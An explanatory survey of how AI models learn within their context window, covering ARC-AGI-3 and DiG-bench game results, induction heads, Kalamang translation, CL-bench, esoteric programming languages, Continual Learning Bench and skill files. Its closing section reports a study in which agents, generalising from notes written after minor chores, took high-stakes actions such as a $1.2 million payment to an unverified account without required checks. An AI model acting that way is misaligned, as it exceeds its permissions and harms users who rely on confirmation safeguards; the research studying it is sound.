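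ARC Prize still reports the Standard score because it wants to compare developers on equal terms and thinks a truly general system should cope with a plain interface. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer because it lets models keep their reasoning between actions, as human testers do. The Standard harness also measures how well a model writes notes to use once its earlier reasoning is gone, a skill the human testers didn't need.

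### How the weaker models failed

ARC Prize also examined what models were doing when they scored below 1%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff reviewed 160 replays. They used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth step and saw the paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero.

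Both models also mistook the games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

Winning one level didn't always help a model with the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character, which happened to work there. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking the targets until the run ended.

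ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to it. OpenAI's finding about the harness casts some doubt on the conclusion about GPT-5.5, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to keep reconsidering the same questions. Memory loss explains Opus 4.7's behavior less well, since its mistaken theories lasted for most of a game.

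### The same kind of game in text

The grid itself may also handicap language models, which read the board as thousands of colour codes, while people see shapes. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) removes this problem by building 70 games out of short strings of text. As in ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many of the games have a creative mode, where the player can experiment without using up the steps allowed for the level.

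At least one person beat every game on a first attempt. Most of the players were puzzle enthusiasts. The researchers encouraged players to use pen and paper, and some played for over an hour at a stretch. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18.

The researchers then gave Gemini a short description of the rules but no advice on strategy, and it won 69. Gemini had therefore usually lost because it hadn't discovered how the game worked, rather than because it couldn't carry out a plan.

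On the levels that both Gemini and people beat, Gemini took an average of 46 steps and people took 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits ARC Prize's observation that models either work a game out or get stuck. The comparison leaves out every level Gemini failed, so it can't show that Gemini discovers rules as well as people do.

Battleday and colleagues also rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games in March, cleared every level of the text versions. It took a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people, and a mean of 29, compared with 47. The text versions couldn't reproduce puzzles that depend on spatial layout, and the software preserved Gemini's reasoning between moves, so replacing the grid with text may not explain the whole improvement. ARC Prize denies that perception is the bottleneck,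 since models have solved some of the original grids with a suitable strategy written into the harness. At a minimum, the very low scores in March made these models look worse at learning than they are.

### Agents that write a program of the game

In July 2026 several teams reported scores of about 99% or 100% on the public games with agents that write software while they play. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, works in a loop. The model writes a program that predicts what the board will look like after each possible action. The harness tests the program against every move made so far and reports any wrong predictions, and the model corrects the code. The model then searches for a winning sequence inside the program, which uses no actions in the real game. The harness carries out this plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the board differs from the prediction.

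Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the 25 public games in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding software, and 99.2% in Schema. It used fewer total actions than the human baseline in every game, and 57% as many over all 183 levels.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games in which people needed the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%.

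| Change to Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stop at the first wrong prediction | 52.4% |

In ls20, for example, the version that didn't stop when a prediction was wrong treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that they weren't, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

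Scores on public games call for caution because builders can tune their software to games they have seen. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that gets 100% just by replaying recorded human moves. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the systems Tycho at 100.0%, Retrodict at 99.9% and baseline1 at 99.0%, but the teams reported these scores themselves. In an earlier test, a harness developed on three of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game it hadn't been built for, but left the model at 0.0% on another.

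Schema's results on other kinds of game are therefore more informative. On the 21 public DiG-bench games, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. Battleday and colleagues had found no benefit from several general-purpose agent harnesses, including one that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Schema's advantage may come from checking a program against the evidence, since giving a model more tools alone didn't help.

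Zeng and colleagues also tried a much longer game, MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms and 100 gems. In 36 hours, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms, using 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players on the game's leaderboard collected a median of 29 gems and visited a median of about 137 rooms, using an average of 65,876 actions. Early in its run, Astra found that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-action route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was correct. The software had condensed the context window at least 20 times in between, so the program file preserved the rule.

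### How far the comparison goes

The most serious doubt is whether the games are as new to the models as they are to people. Battleday and colleagues speculate that developers now train models on so many practice environments that a new short game often falls between ones the model has already played. ARC Prize believes its earlier puzzles had a similar problem. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle, though the prompt didn't mention the colour code. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the ones it solves.

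The big jumps on ARC-AGI-3 are somewhat suspect as well. In the list that Zeng and colleagues compiled, the models that made them, Opus 5 and Astra, are also the only ones whose training data extends past the benchmark's release in March 2026. They could have trained on the public games and on discussion of them.

This can't be the full explanation, because the semi-private games are different and harder. Fable 5's training data stops in January 2026, before most of the public games were available, and it still reached 58.7% on them with ordinary coding software. But general training on games may well have helped all of these models, and counting actions doesn't measure that prior knowledge. Astra's result is good evidence that a heavily trained model can learn a new game of this type from very little play, but it doesn't show how much training that ability required.

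The count also excludes computation. An agent that searches thousands of positions inside its own program has in a sense played thousands of moves, but ARC Prize counts only the moves it makes on the real board. People's thinking between moves isn't counted either. Excluding computation is correct for sample efficiency in the strict sense, which measures how much experience the player needed. It is also sensible where actions are expensive or risky and computing power is cheap. It would be wrong for deciding whether a model learns more cheaply than a person. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for finishing.

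The games' fixed rules and goals also make them unusually well suited to exact reasoning. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one observation can be enough to establish what an action does there, and a program can reproduce the entire history without error. Players also know they have done the right thing when a level ends. Someone learning unfamiliar office software often gets no such signal, and a colleague may change the data while they work. ARC Prize gave each person only one visit to each game, so the human baselines don't measure how much better people would have played the next day.

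## Learning from examples and manuals in the context window

The models that played these games learned the rules within the context window, without any change to their weights. A person can also put a manual or worked examples in the window so that the model doesn't have to learn the rules by exploring.

### How fixed weights can learn

The weights determine how a model processes text, and that processing lets any passage influence the ones after it. Researchers call the mechanism that connects them attention. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers representing the token and what the model has worked out about it so far. A component called an attention head turns this list into three shorter ones. The query represents the information that would be useful at this point, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is the information itself. The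 head compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point and gives each a score, *s*. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

*share of token j = exp(s_j) ÷ (sum of exp(s) over all those tokens)*

The head adds up the values in these proportions and passes the result on.

Suppose a text contains the made-up words "blick dax", and "blick" appears again a page later. If each word is one token, two attention heads are enough to predict that "dax" comes next. The first head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the numbers representing "dax" include the information that it followed "blick". At the second "blick", the second head's query best matches "dax", because "dax" followed "blick" before, and the head raises the probability of "dax" as the next word. Anthropic researchers named the second head an induction head. The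 weights need no information about "blick" for this to work, because they hold a general rule for finding what followed a token earlier in the text.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models took away much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes coincided. Researchers have no comparably complete account of how a model applies an unfamiliar tax code, a far more complex task than copying a word.

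A broader view is that pretraining teaches a general procedure for learning from examples. Books and web pages often introduce a name, a notation or a format and then use it. A model that learns the new usage quickly predicts the rest of the text better, so training strengthens that ability. Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford tested a simple version of this idea in 2022. They trained a network on lists of numerical examples, with each list generated by a different random linear function. Given a list from a new function, the network predicted the next answer about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. It needed only a few dozen examples of the new function, though it had first trained on millions of other lists.

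Examples in the context window don't always teach a model anything. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues showed that on many classification tasks, models did nearly as well with randomly labelled examples as with correctly labelled ones. Those models were mostly using the examples to recognise a kind of task they already knew. A good test of learning therefore needs material that wasn't in the model's training data.

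### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include a comprehensive grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. Models received as much of this as they could handle and then translated new sentences. One person also learned Kalamang from the same materials and took the test.

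Tanzer and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters they shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for the human learner. No model at the time could process the whole book well. Early in 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a much longer context window, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner had. The comparison is with only one person, but the result was still impressive for a model that started with almost no knowledge of Kalamang.

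The result is weaker evidence that models can learn from grammar explanations than it first seemed. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested the book's translated example sentences and its explanations separately, and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. In one test sentence, the model given only the examples was the only version to get "coconut leaves" mostly right, though it missed "one hundred". Given only the explanations, it got "one hundred" but couldn't translate the word for the leaves. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on the example sentences did about as well as a language model given the book. We don't know how much the human learner relied on the explanations, so this isn't clearly a difference between models and people.

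These models are now old, and more recent tests use other material. *ConlangBench* (2026) uses constructed languages, which have published grammars and dictionaries. Well-known ones such as Lojban have enough of an online following that a model may have learned them during training, so a good translation doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the context window.

### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

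Tencent's CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *CL-bench* (2026), tests much more than translation. (It is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, the source of the database example.) Experts wrote 500 contexts, with 1,899 tasks attached. The contexts contain knowledge that models were very unlikely to have, such as the laws and precedents of a fictional country, a new programming language, or the manual for a newly released product. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. When the researchers withheld the contexts as a check, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

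When given the contexts, the ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. All ten date from 2025 and have successors, so these scores reflect the state of the field at the start of 2026. The ranking doesn't include people.

The scores also understate the models' performance, because an answer had to meet all of a task's criteria, and tasks averaged 16.6 of them. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro partly succeeded at learning from a drone system's documentation, but its answer met only two of the four criteria and could not have been used to fly the drone. The user had asked for an urgent delivery and told the model to call a function that skipped the safety checks. The model correctly refused, because the documentation listed no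 such function, but it left out the legally required request for airspace and never filled in the drone's number or destination.

A failed answer could contain more than one kind of error. For every model, more than half of the failed answers ignored something relevant in the context, and at least 60% misused something in it. At least a third broke formatting instructions, which is a failure to follow instructions more than a failure to learn. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only a little, raising its score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

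Models did best when they could find and apply an explicit provision. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on regulations. They did much worse at giving legal advice, which required weighing evidence and deciding which principles mattered. They averaged 11.8% on tasks that involved inferring a law from experimental data or working within a simulated environment.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods that use more elaborate software gave limited gains on Tencent's CL-bench over supplying the full context. It also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the context, and most were stated outright. The models generally had the information but failed to use it. *CLBench-V* (2026), a test with documents, charts and maps, distinguishes failures in which the model missed the evidence, misapplied it,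 or never acquired the new concept.

### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

Rare programming languages allow a cleaner test, because a computer can check the answers and the same problems can be set in a familiar language for comparison. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short problems to solve in languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change the numbers in it. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like play scripts. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had 684,596 projects tagged Python and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

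The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare languages, with the documentation in the context window, no model scored above 6.2%. Adding three solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Letting the model run its program and correct it up to five times raised the best score to 11.2%. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models' lack of familiarity with the languages was the bottleneck.

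Three months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models a workspace where they could write files and run code any number of times, but still allowed only three official submissions per problem. GPT-5.4's results changed substantially.

| Language | Documentation only | Up to five corrections | Full workspace |
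|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

So GPT-5.4's zero on Whitespace showed that it couldn't write a correct program without much chance to experiment, not that it was unable to learn the language. Most human programmers probably couldn't write one under those conditions either, though neither study tested people. Averaged over the four languages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% of the problems with the full workspace and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%, although the two score within three points of each other on a standard test of Python repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones in this study.

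The best models often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge code instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. On one problem, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of output passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4's total on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus's from 64 to 27. Much of their success therefore came from using a language they already knew well. But GPT-5.4's 29 was still far more than the 2 of 80 problems it had solved from documentation alone, so it also became much better at writing Brainfuck directly once it could test its work.

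A model's existing abilities strongly affect what it can learn from its context. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than Opus, solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without a written description of Opus's approach in its instructions. With a small library of working helper code, it solved 64. With the same library, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

Experimenting also helps AI systems learn unfamiliar programming languages that people use for real work. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that explores the documentation of Cangjie, a recent language from Huawei, and runs code to check its understanding. The agent significantly outperformed both fine-tuning and a system that only retrieved relevant passages. But it depends on good documentation and informative error messages, which a company's internal software may not have.

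### Tutorial videos and single demonstrations

People also learn by watching someone else. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (November 2026), Zhao, Fountas and Wang built a system that turns videos into a written textbook for a model, without changing the model's weights. The system generates questions about each video, keeps those that the model can't yet answer, and rewrites the relevant chapters until the model answers more of them. To answer a new question, the model reads the table of contents and then up to three chapters.

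The researchers tested it on 110 multiple-choice questions about chess openings, taken from videos that the system hadn't seen. GPT-5.2 scored 37.3% without help, 48.2% with a textbook based on 12 videos, and 64.6% with one based on 48. Searching the videos' subtitles for relevant passages produced no such improvement, with scores between 37.3% and 43.6%. In games between two copies of GPT-5.2, the one with the textbook had the better position after three moves 69% of the time. The method also worked on Adobe Photoshop tutorials, raising the score of a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 21.2% to 49.7%.

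Pictures helped a lot on the chess questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 71.8% with a textbook built from video frames and subtitles, but only 62.1% with one built from subtitles alone, barely more than the 60.0% it scored by searching the subtitles directly.

The researchers also watched the videos and took the test. They scored higher than the system and often learned an opening from a single good tutorial. They say they aren't a representative sample, and since they chose to study chess tutorials, they may well be better at chess than most people. Their results still suggest that people need fewer videos than the system does. The system also processes each video far more intensively than a viewer does, making an average of 102 model calls for a video of about 13 minutes. Its models had already been trained on a vast amount of text, which very probably included a good deal about chess openings.

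*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports that a two-armed robot learned new manipulation skills from one human video each, in an average of 29 seconds. The system estimates the robot's progress through the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and chooses movements to produce that view. Its success rate averaged 62%, with 20 attempts per task. The best competing method reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task, which took more than four hours of data collection and training. That method's performance on older skills also fell to 43%, while the new system kept its old skills because its weights hadn't changed.

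Nearly all of the learning happened before those 29 seconds. The model had already trained on 193,462 recorded robot movements from 229 tasks, an average of 845 per task, and on 5,847 human videos paired with robot movements. The new tasks required skills absent from that training, so this is real generalisation from a single example. But the robot already controlled its arms and grippers well and was fitting a new procedure to them. An adult copying a new recipe does something similar, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often a person would succeed after one viewing.

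### Why longer contexts are harder

On Tencent's CL-bench, every model that the researchers plotted scored lower on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. Some of the drop may be because longer contexts come with harder tasks.

Another possible reason is that the attention formula divides a head's attention among all the tokens in the context, so the relevant token's share can shrink as the context grows. If a head gives the one relevant token a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0, the relevant token gets 96% of the head's attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 2% among a million. Real models have many heads and can learn to score more sharply, but they need training on long texts to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that quality may degrade when a developer trains a model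 on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

Longer texts also require more computation and memory. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The software stores each token's keys and values in a cache to avoid recalculating them. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token takes up about 0.33 megabytes of cache, so a million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Newer designs store less per token, but the cache still grows with the text.

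Without a saved cache, the model has to reread everything at each step. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each of 100 steps ends with a history of 200,000 tokens but processes about 10 million in total. *Cartridges* proposes training a much smaller cache on a set of documents in advance. In its tests, this matched the quality of using the full text with 38.6 times less memory. Each set of documents needs its own training run, so the method is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about the same set.

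### Could the window hold six months on the job?

Employers often say that new employees take six months or more to become productive. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel presents the case that a model could gain the same experience without changing its weights. Because training only has to be done once, users just need the model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at this. If context windows keep growing, they might eventually hold all six months of experience.

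Six months is about 1,000 working hours. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that comes to 2 million words, or perhaps 2.7 million tokens, which is only a little more than the largest current windows hold. The window is therefore nearly big enough for a job done entirely in text. But most other jobs also involve seeing screens, faces and rooms, and Patel's estimate for all the senses implies at least 100 million tokens in six months. Current windows are far too small for that unless the software discards almost everything.

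Patel objects that a cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that people compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them generalise. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that natural learners have no hard boundary between the present context and long-term learning, since changes in the brain can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. These comparisons with people explain why a better system might look different, but they don't show that a long window would fail.

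His objection about lost experience is stronger, but it needs some qualification. An employer could save the cache at the end of a session and start every new session from it, or run many copies with the same six months of experience. However, there is no simple way to merge what those copies then learn separately. The next model also couldn't use the saved cache and would have to reread the whole history. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and he complains that almost none of this work improves the models, even though it shows what people want from them and where they go wrong.

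## Improving over a series of related tasks

Six months of experience in a context window would be worth storing only if it improved the model's work. A high score at the end doesn't show improvement, because the model might have done just as well on its first day. Rising scores don't prove it either, because the later tasks may be easier.

In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues deal with both problems by comparing each system's stateful run, in which it keeps its experience, with its stateless run, in which it starts every task afresh. Whatever makes a task easy or hard for that system affects both runs, so the difference comes from the experience. If *r* is the reward, the gain on task *t* is

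*g_t = r_t (stateful) − r_t (stateless)*

Each domain measures reward in its own unit, such as profit per hand in poker, so the researchers combine domains using the normalised gain:

*normalised gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) ÷ (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)*

They also report a normalised reward, which replaces the system's own stateless reward in this formula with GPT-5.4's. It ranks systems by how well they performed, regardless of how much of that performance came from learning along the way.

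The comparison works only if the tasks contain something the model hasn't already learned. The researchers therefore built each domain around hidden patterns that recur across tasks, such as an opponent's betting habits. Two or three experts per domain checked that the work was realistic and that knowledge from early tasks would help with later ones.

### Forty questions about one database

In the database domain, a system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, such as how many verified purchases there are in electronics. The researchers abbreviated the column names and gave the three product categories different structures, so a query that works for office products may fail for musical instruments. They also added a decoy column of out-of-date average ratings that covers only 30% of the office products.

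A correct answer scores the unused fraction of the 15-query budget, and a wrong answer scores zero. A system that remembers where electronics reviews record verified purchases can answer the example question after one query instead of two or three.

After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains. A system that relies on its earlier knowledge will therefore query the old column and get the wrong prices without an error message.

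Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best in this domain, with a total reward of 22.05 and a total gain of 13.85. Its stateless runs must therefore have earned 22.05 − 13.85 = 8.20. Over 40 questions, the mean reward was 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without it. The maximum is 1, for answering every question correctly with no exploratory queries, so the normalised gain is

*(0.551 − 0.205) ÷ (1 − 0.205) = 0.436, or 43.6%*

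If a wrong answer is counted as using all 15 queries, the system averaged 6.7 queries per question with experience and 11.9 without it.

No system could realistically reach the maximum, because even one with perfect knowledge of the database would have to run a query to count the purchases. At one query per question, its mean reward would be 0.933. With that mean reward, Claude Code's normalised gain would be 92%, so the 43.6% is somewhat better than it looks when compared with 100%.

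### Results in six domains

The other five domains are radio-spectrum monitoring, disease survival estimates, poker, sales forecasting and fixing bugs in two software projects. Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a method for retaining experience. Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest method, keeping its full history in the context window, had both the highest normalised reward and the highest normalised gain. The table compares this combination with other methods that used the same model or GPT-5.4.

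| Method | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |

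ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost twice as much as the winner and gained a third as much. Notepads also did worse than the full history with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro (a gain of 9.4% against 6.2%). With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, matched the full history's gain at almost the same cost. The margins of error are wide, at 9.1 points either way for GPT-5.4's full history. The evidence against dedicated memory systems is therefore strongest for ACE and weakest for Mem0.

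The series are also short, at 12 to 120 tasks, which favours keeping the full history in the context window. Memory software should be more useful when the history no longer fits. The study didn't test systems that update their weights.

The winning system's average normalised gain was 25.4%, but gains varied widely between domains. The reported totals imply a gain of 71% in sales forecasting, 23–25% in the database, spectrum and bug-fixing domains, 7% in disease survival and 3% in poker. Sales forecasting therefore accounted for nearly half of the average. Each sales task provides one store's sales for the past year and requires forecasts for three stores. A system that keeps files from earlier tasks simply has more data to work with, which is useful but less impressive than working out how an opponent plays.

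Systems did worse with experience in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and domain, though many of these declines were small enough to be due to chance. In poker, for example, Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per hand when it started every hand afresh, but only 1.0 when it kept a notepad.

A high gain can also come from a poor starting point. In the disease domain, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest reward. Its estimates without notes were so bad that it had a lot of room to improve.

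Asawa and colleagues had experts review the tasks but not take the test, so there is no human baseline, and nobody knows whether a person would gain 30% or 80%. The models of early 2026 fell short of much of the theoretically possible improvement, but the results don't show how far they were behind people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

### How experience misled the models

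Some systems overreacted to the latest feedback. In one sales run, the agent scored 0.945 and decided it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York. It replaced its forecast with a flat one of about 228 a year for five years. When the next score was 0.936, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast a rise from 321 a year to 580. The agent changed its forecast of the long-run trend twice, although the overall score had hardly changed.

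Agents also dismissed relevant knowledge. In the disease domain, agents estimate survival for 36 groups of patients after each of a series of studies, and each study measures only some of the traits that define the groups. By the fifteenth study, one agent had seen earlier studies that measured the traits missing from this one, but it concluded that 28 of the groups belonged to some other study and gave all of them the same three survival figures. It earned 0.005, when the average maximum was 0.162.

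Other systems kept their early beliefs after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues describe this as common, though they don't give a worked example. They also found that GPT-5.4 with its full history, like ACE, got virtually no benefit from experience on the first task after conditions changed.

These failures need different remedies. Giving more weight to recent evidence would help a system that keeps relying on an old price column, but it would make the bed-frame forecasts even more erratic. A good learner has to determine whether a surprising result reflects noise or a real change, and none of the methods tested does this reliably.

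### Skill files

Notes may be more useful if they describe how to do something. A skill file is a written procedure for one kind of task, covering when to use it, what steps to take and when to stop. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic published as an open standard in December 2025, each skill is a folder containing a main text file and any supporting material. The agent first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens the full text if the description fits the task, so a large library takes up little of the context window.

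People write most skill files, but software can also compile them from an agent's successful attempts. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a service of this kind built by their employer, Zep AI. It works as follows:

1. The software records each attempt as a list of events with an outcome. The agent's own claim of success isn't enough, so a tool, a person or an outside system has to confirm it.
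2. A language model drafts a procedure from the confirmed successes. It cites the events that support each claim and replaces names and identifiers with placeholders.
3. A second model role judges every claim against the evidence, while ordinary code checks that the cited events exist.
4. Scanners look for private data and for instructions that an attacker may have planted in a tool's output. If the skill passes, agents can use it on later tasks.

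The service also keeps score of how each skill performs. A skill's place in the search results depends partly on a weight,

*w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) ÷ (k + t)*

where *n* is the number of independent successes behind the skill, *t* is the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, *s* is how many of those succeeded, and *k* sets how much the original evidence counts. If *k* is 4, a skill based on a single success starts at 0.5. If three of its first four uses fail, it drops to (2 + 1) ÷ 8, or 0.375.

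In the main experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted three sets of simulated work tasks: customer service at a bank, operating apps through code, and office administration under written policies. The service compiled skills from the model's successful attempts. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and task set, by between 4.5 and 18.8 percentage points.

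Extra reasoning sometimes raised the pass rate more than skills did. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the pass rate with skills at the lowest reasoning effort, and the second is the pass rate without skills at the highest.

| Task set | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer service | 21.6% / 38.9% | 28.9% / 43.3% | 50.8% / 46.4% |
| Operating apps | 87.3% / 91.4% | 94.8% / 92.7% | 97.3% / 91.8% |
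| Office administration | 37.9% / 33.3% | 45.3% / 35.8% | 56.8% / 49.9% |

Low effort with the skills beat maximum effort without them in six of the nine cases. At the bank, two of the three models did much better by thinking longer. The two approaches also work together. At maximum effort, adding the skills raised Haiku's pass rate at the bank from 43.3% to 51.8%.

These experiments mostly show cheap models repeating work that a stronger model has already done. On the bank tasks that Opus passed in all four of its attempts, the skills added 17.0 points. On the tasks it never passed, they added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Repeating work this way is valuable to a company that handles the same requests every day, but the results aren't good evidence that skills help with new requests.

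A smaller experiment tested that more directly. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, played 204 text-based household games, and the service compiled 22 skills from the model's runs. In rooms that the practice games hadn't used, the model's success rate rose from 42.8% without the skills to 75.4% with them. The starting score was low partly because every prompt contained the same solved example, which showed how to put an object somewhere even when the game was about heating one. When the example matched the type of game, Qwen scored 74.6% without any skills, so the better example alone helped nearly as much as the 22 skills had. With both, it scored 82.8%.

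### Saving procedures as code

Agents can also save a procedure as a program so that they don't have to work through the steps again. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 126 tasks with a lot of internal repetition, such as compiling the same information about several dog breeds. When a sequence of tool calls worked, the agent could turn it into a short program. The software then checked the code and rejected it if, for example, more than half of the output fields were empty or zero.

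With saved programs, GPT-5.2's success rate rose only from 87% to 90%, but its average token use per task fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million. Programs also transferred between tasks of the same type. When Gemini 3 Pro started the hardest tasks with programs from the easier versions, it solved 19 of 21 instead of 16.

GPT-5.2's success rate fell to 79% when saved programs could call one another. In one failure, a program that looked up dog breeds returned a blank for a rare breed's temperament. The program that called it crashed on the blank, which caused a third program, compiling an encyclopedia, to fail too. People who build on a colleague's work have the same problem, but they may notice the blank and look up the answer elsewhere.

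The savings depended heavily on which model wrote the programs. In a test on eight hard tasks, programs written by Claude cut token use by 54–81% for all four models that used them, including Claude. With programs written by MiniMax's model, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase.

### Harmful lessons from harmless sessions

A procedure that worked for the task that produced it can also be wrong for the next one. In one case Chalef and colleagues found, two versions of a task used different rules: one asked for songs the user had "liked and downloaded", the other for songs "liked or downloaded". Their service merged the two versions into one skill and kept only one of the rules.

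The consequences can be much more serious when the memory concerns what an agent may do without asking. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session and gave the agent a simulated task with far higher stakes. In one example, it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

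Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never took such an action without the necessary check. With their own notes, Sonnet acted without the check in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. The chores all involved coding, but the notes had just as large an effect on everyday tasks.

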